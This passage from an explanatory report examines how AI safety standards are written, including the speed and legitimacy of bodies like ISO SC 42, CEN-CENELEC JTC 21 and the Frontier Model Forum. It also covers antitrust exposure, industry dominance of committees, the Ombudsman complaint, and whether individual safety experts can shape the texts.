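| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | Experts from national bodies | Over three years from approval | Private certification bodies | Public comments and national votes |
| Frontier Model Forum reports, on safety frameworks | The Forum and its member companies | Three reports by June 2025 | Nobody | No vote |
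| AILuminate, on unsafe chatbot answers | Companies and researchers | About 14 months | MLCommons, by testing | Some take part in the working group |
| EU code, on general-purpose models | 13 independent experts | Just over nine months | The European Commission | Comments from nearly 1,000 participants |
| CAISSI practices, on AI incidents | Three US agencies | About five months after a workshop | Nobody | Feedback from a NIST consortium |
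| SAFA, on testing, incidents and auditors | Undecided | Launch planned by early 2027 | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House accord, on controls and audits | Each company, for its own controls | Four months from signing to the last deadline | An auditor the company hires | None so far |

### Who is left out

A small group of experts can agree quickly because it doesn't have to persuade many people. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates three possible groups of countries on how quickly they could respond to new technology, how much expertise they have and how legitimate others would consider them. A group of like-minded governments, including Britain, Japan and the United States, scores high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. A group as broad as SC 42 gets the opposite scores. A group built around the United States and China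 scores high on expertise and in between on speed and legitimacy.

These ratings are judgements, but they help match groups with subjects. The study suggests that like-minded governments could agree on safety thresholds, while a group including China might begin with plans for responding to incidents. Incident plans seem easier to agree on because a country can adopt them without accepting another country's view of how much risk is tolerable.

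China has a vote in SC 42 but isn't in the international network of institutes, although it has its own institute. A Chinese developer would have little reason to follow a threshold written by its American rivals, and Chinese officials might suspect that the threshold was meant to slow their companies down. Small firms have the same problem with faster bodies to a lesser degree, whereas they can at least comment on a draft ISO standard through their national body.

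Trade law also favours bodies that every country can join. Mexico challenged American rules on "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna, citing a definition from a regional agreement. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body decided that this definition was not an international standard, because countries could join the agreement only by invitation. Rules from SAFA would probably fail the same test. A government that copied them into a product regulation would then lack the protection that the WTO gives to regulations based on international standards.

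### Safety agreements and antitrust law

Rival developers face antitrust risk when they agree on safety rules, as they do when they share safety information. On 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The lawsuit doesn't prove that such coordination is illegal, but companies could face similar claims long before a new standards body publishes anything.

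Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for new regulations. He worried that they might be trying to keep competitors out. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the government task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with the six companies, so the government is encouraging some cooperation while warning against more.

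An agreement to test new models for longer would get two rival developers out of their Prisoner's Dilemma. It would also delay both products and give customers less choice in the meantime, which is the kind of effect antitrust law exists to prevent.

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of the reason. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A 2004 law, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, requires courts to use the rule of reason for organisations that develop voluntary consensus standards. If such an organisation notifies the federal antitrust authorities of its work and later loses an antitrust case, it pays actual damages instead of the usual triple damages, plus legal costs.

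To qualify, an organisation needs open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals procedure and decisions by consensus. Much the same features make formal bodies slow. A body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled might be quick enough to keep up with their models but fail to qualify. The 2004 law doesn't cover talks about prices or dividing up markets, and it protects the organisation but not the companies that take part.

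Companies can also abuse an open procedure. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic conduit maker sued, and a jury put its losses at $3.8 million, before the tripling of damages under antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel producer Allied Tube, which had helped organise the vote, was not immune from antitrust law. Outvoting a rival would take far fewer people in a body with three founding companies.

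### Write quickly, standardise later

Many people in the field would rather combine the two systems than choose between them. Fast bodies would write and test detailed specifications, and ISO or a similar body would adopt the ones that lasted. This fits Roberts and Ziosi's view that formal bodies should handle trailing-edge matters. The AI Act already provides for this sequence. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can rely on the code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard replaces it, but the Commission hasn't yet requested one.

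Faster bodies can also take the outline of a risk assessment from ISO and spend their time on the parts that are new. Ziosi and colleagues note that recent proposals for managing frontier risks, including the EU's code, build indirectly on both formal risk standards and developers' safety frameworks.

Content provenance is a good test of the combined approach. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021 to develop a way to attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits. They published version 1.0 of their specification less than a year later. OpenAI began adding these records to images from its DALL·E 3 model in February 2024, so the specification changed a frontier developer's practice without first becoming an ISO standard.

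The coalition also took its specification to ISO, where it became project 22144, and its supporters expected publication in 2025. Even then, the ISO edition would have come about three years after version 1.0, and the coalition had already released version 2.0 in January 2024. ISO approval could still help a government that wants to require provenance records, but developers didn't need to wait for it. Another weakness is that people can remove the records from a file.

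A specification can be slow to change after a formal body adopts it, as happened with the PDF. Adobe had controlled the format since 1993 and announced in January 2007 that it would hand the specification to ISO. ISO was able to publish it as a standard in July 2008, only about 17 months later, because the text was complete and millions of people already used the format. The next major edition did not appear until 2017. Nine years between editions is tolerable for a document format but would be far too long for a test of whether a model can attack computer networks.

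Neither example is a perfect guide to safety rules. The PDF is a network standard, so software makers supported it without being forced. ISO's approval wouldn't make developers follow a rule that delays a dangerous model. ISO and IEC also don't adopt specifications automatically, because they work on what their members propose. And once large companies have built their products around a specification, a committee may find it hard to change the parts that favour those companies.

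A formal standard can also refer to an outside document instead of copying it. For example, ISO could require developers to test chatbots with a named benchmark and let MLCommons choose the prompts. A reference to a specific edition would go out of date with that edition. If the reference specified no edition, the newest would apply automatically, but MLCommons could change the standard's requirements without a vote by ISO's members.

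## Who writes the standards, and can one contributor make a difference?

Employees of companies and consultancies make up roughly half of the main European AI committee and probably do more than half of the drafting. A single outside expert can still reach an influential post there, but the public record doesn't show that any safety-minded contributor has changed a particular requirement.

### Who sits on the committees

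CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the experts on JTC 21, their joint AI committee, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own for *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn for people who said they were members or whom others described as members, and added a few names from other online profiles. It found 143 people.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
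| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, and Amazon had two. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one representative.

The count depends on what people say online. Consultants, for instance, have a commercial reason to advertise their membership, so LinkedIn may overstate their share. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so the search missed at least 57. If the total was 200, companies and consultancies had between 39% and 68% of the members, depending on how many of the missing people came from those two groups.

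The Commission accepted at the time that industry had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. A year later, it cited the survey in which other groups made up more than half of the experts. A task group inside JTC 21 had collected those figures with a questionnaire, so they depend on who answered. The non-industry majority also included "independents", some of whom may be consultants.

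Membership lists from national committees are firmer evidence. People from industry made up 56% of the members in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025). Only two of the 89 people on the British committee came from civil society.

Most members don't write anything. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work and at most five draft the text.

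Accounts differ on who sits on SC 42, the international AI standards committee. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources described it as almost entirely big technology companies, and its chair was a vice president in Huawei's research arm. But one of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed called AI the most diverse standards work they had joined. Both descriptions could be accurate if the members come from many countries but few kinds of employer. Poorer countries send smaller delegations, which often abstain.

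### What money and time can do

Another of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees compared people whom big technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. These are extremes. Still, five hours a week adds up to about 780 hours over a 36-month project, a total that someone working 80 hours a week would pass in the tenth week.

Newcomers also have to learn the procedure. One interviewee estimated that this takes more than 18 months, while ISO's normal schedules for developing a standard range from 18 to 36 months. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that just getting access to the documents took nine months.

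The EU funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in European standards work. They can take part but can't vote. The European Commission says the consumer body receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' body €366,000, to cover all subjects, not just AI. The groups do hold some important posts. For example, the small-business body leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management.

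A multinational can have employees on several national AI committees at once. In each country where it has an office, it can usually pay to join the standards body and put an employee on the committee. It can also hire consultants, who don't have to name their clients publicly. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about watching people from seven countries make nearly the same point, then realising that they all had the same manager.

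In a working group, where experts speak for themselves, seven experts voicing a company's view can make it look like an international consensus. Formal votes are harder to win this way. To block an ISO draft on which 40 members vote, the company would have to win over 11 national committees that also have other members. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations to JTC 21, but a delegation's leader must present the position that the national committee agreed on. The leader still has some leeway. One JTC 21 expert said, "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

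Companies can also influence a European standard before the European work starts. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of those texts, and six of the editors worked for companies. The European consumer and trade union bodies have no automatic place on the international committees, so they may first see a text after its structure is settled.

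The side with more participants doesn't always get its way. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality management standard. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year, and some of its sources suspected that companies wanted the delay. The companies also had a simpler reason to favor ISO/IEC 42001, since many of them already used it or planned to.

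The Commission's view that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fit the law probably strongly influenced that dispute. No equivalent authority checks SC 42's drafts against a law, so a well-staffed company may more easily get its way there.

### The frontier developers that stayed away

OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the formal committees when Roberts and Ziosi did their interviews. Interviewees said these companies have no tradition of committee work and little reason to learn the procedure, because their models work well without a common safety standard. They have preferred faster bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum.

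Without a public membership list, outsiders can't readily tell whether Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic now takes part in writing the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found at least one current Google employee on JTC 21 in January 2025 but didn't say whether that person worked at Google DeepMind, and it named nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three laboratories' ISO/IEC 42001 certificates don't show whether they take part, because a company can pass an audit without having helped to write the standard.

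These developers' absence gives them less control over rules that might one day bind them, but it also leaves the committees without the people who know most about unreleased models.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the public should know who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to the expert groups that advise it on policy.

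The Commission replied that those rules wouldn't suit a standards committee. The Commission's advisers must have no conflict of interest, and the same condition would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. It also said it couldn't publish the names of the experts' employers because it didn't have them. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wasn't fully satisfied. In a letter published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards but not on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require of the standards bodies.

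The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 mostly favoured the Commission. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She also made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency. She used that call for transparency as the title of the public announcement two days later, which makes the outcome sound more critical than it was.

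The suggestions aren't binding, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit. Her decision also doesn't settle whether companies dominate the drafting, because she was judging the Commission's conduct.

### What an editor can do

An editor, sometimes called a project leader, turns a working group's decisions into successive drafts and helps the group work through comments on them. A convenor runs the working group and judges when it has reached consensus. Committees appoint editors by resolution. In April 2024, for example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 backed Yonosuke Harada of Japan as editor of planned guidelines for auditing AI management systems.

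That resolution gives Harada's country but not his employer, which can be just as relevant. In a 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory linked Marta Janczarski, the editor of ISO/IEC 42001, to Microsoft and said she was also JTC 21's editor on the same subject.

Much of an editor's influence comes from working on a text before other people have strong views about it. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, says drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies can send in their internal policies, and whoever has a policy ready can set the framework for others. A safety group that brings a well-drafted section has the same advantage.

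But editors need the working group to agree to what they write. National bodies also comment and usually vote, and the Commission checks harmonised standards. An editor probably has the most freedom on technical matters that few members know well, such as how to report a red-teaming exercise, and the least on requirements that would cost companies a lot.

James Gealy shows that someone from a small organisation can get these posts. He spent 15 years as an electrical engineer testing and operating spacecraft and now leads standards work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks. According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), he edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, the document on benchmarking and red teaming, and co-edits the European standard on AI risk management. He also leads a preliminary SC 42 project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications.

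The European standard will give companies that follow it a presumption of conformity if the Commission cites it. But no law rewards companies for following ISO/IEC 42119-8, which AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy* lists as a technical specification, not a full standard.

### The search for a changed text

Gealy's posts show that he has access, but not what he changed. To establish that, an outsider would need a draft from before his proposal, the proposal and a later draft that adopted it. The committees keep all of these confidential.

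The most promising candidate is the European risk management draft, prEN 18228. DIN's *AI Risk Management* reproduces its scope, which excludes managing risks that organisations themselves face. The draft also requires AI providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. This departs from the ISO approach, which could let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profits and opportunities. An expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody at SC 42 had challenged ISO's definition of risk until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

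Gealy can't take sole credit for this. The AI Act is about risks to people, and the Commission had already objected to ISO's notion of risk, so the drafters had little choice about the general direction. The committee revised the scope around the time it sent the draft to the Commission in December 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), but nothing public shows who proposed the new wording. The draft still sets no limit on acceptable risk.

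A smaller contribution can be traced to one person, Koen Holtman, a standards expert at the AI Standards Lab. In 2024 the drafters planned to add a "Risk Catalogue" to the same standard, listing sources of AI risk, the harm each could cause and possible ways to reduce it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that Holtman had prepared a style guide to help newcomers write entries. The guide may have influenced many entries, but it was advice to contributors and not part of the standard.

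The drafters were also filling the catalogue from PLOT4ai, a public library of AI threats designed by the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá. Her case shows that openly published material can reach a committee.

It is unclear what happened to the catalogue. In July 2026 Portail Qualité listed a checklist for AI risk management as a separate technical report in development. If the catalogue became part of that report, its entries will probably be advice that gives companies no presumption of conformity.

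The public record therefore can't be used to trace a change in a requirement to SaferAI or the AI Standards Lab. They may still have had an effect, but an expert who won an important change would struggle to prove it without breaking the rules. Success stories aren't reliable evidence either, because people who become editors are more likely to appear on podcasts than people who gave up after a year of meetings.

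### What taking part costs

CEN and CENELEC don't pay the experts who write their standards. Experts also normally cover their own travel, and national bodies typically charge a fee to join, according to the guide *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, updated 2025). Some grants exist for academics, small firms and civil society groups. Without a grant, an expert needs an employer or funder who will pay for years of work and see very little of it, because experts can't share working drafts or details of the discussions.

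Confidentiality also makes the work worse. A safety researcher who isn't sure whether a proposed test makes sense can't post the draft online and ask colleagues to find its flaws.

The text may then lose the expert's additions. National bodies sometimes ask for opposite changes, and the working group has to find a compromise or reject one side. Pouget and colleagues explain that the group may also drop very controversial material, even if the standard then fails to cover everything the Commission requested. Passages that would force a company to do something expensive are most at risk, and these are often the ones a safety expert cares about most.

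A weak standard can also do harm by protecting poor practice. Shrishak gives the example of a company that follows every prescribed step for finding and correcting bias in its data. Its system could still discriminate, yet the company would benefit from the presumption of conformity if the Commission had cited the standard.

Safety experts can't prevent a weak standard by staying away, since the committee can publish one without them. That danger is a reason to stay away only if an expert's involvement would help a bad draft pass or make it look more trustworthy than it is. An expert can reduce the danger by objecting during drafting, but confidentiality makes it hard to warn the public.

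An easier way to contribute is to comment on a European draft during its public enquiry, which anybody can do without joining the committee. The working group can reject a comment, but if a national body supports that comment, the group may lose that country's vote. This is probably the best option for somebody with a few days to spare and a specific correction to make.

### Standards, legislation or model testing

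The value of spending years on a committee, rather than on legislation or model testing, depends partly on what the expert thinks is missing. If the problem is that developers may release models that are too dangerous, working on legislation is more direct, because a legislature can set a limit and punish companies that exceed it. The European risk management draft lets the provider set that limit. But legislation is uncertain too, because laws can be weakened or repealed, as Colorado's was.

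If nobody can measure a danger reliably, testing models should come first. Developers can use a good test immediately, and a committee needs evidence that a method works before standardising it. Testing and standards work can support each other. SaferAI, for example, also models how frontier systems could make cyberattacks worse, which gives Gealy technical material to bring to his committees.

Committee work is more attractive when a law already gives the finished standard some force, drafting is at an early stage, and the expert has a realistic chance of becoming an editor. These conditions rarely occur together. The European risk management standard has a clear route to legal force, but its draft went out for public enquiry in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), so a newcomer would arrive late. SC 42's preliminary project on AI safety is at a much earlier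 stage, but no law depends on it.

The expert's skills matter as well. Someone with a background in quality management, like Gealy, may enjoy negotiating over clauses and be good at it. A researcher who can design new tests gives up more by spending 18 months learning committee procedure. Who would otherwise do the work also matters. When perhaps five people are writing a text, another capable author could make a noticeable difference, but some legislators' offices and testing teams are just as short of expertise.

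An expert with no long-term funding and little chance of becoming an editor will probably do more by publishing material that drafters can use, as Barberá did.
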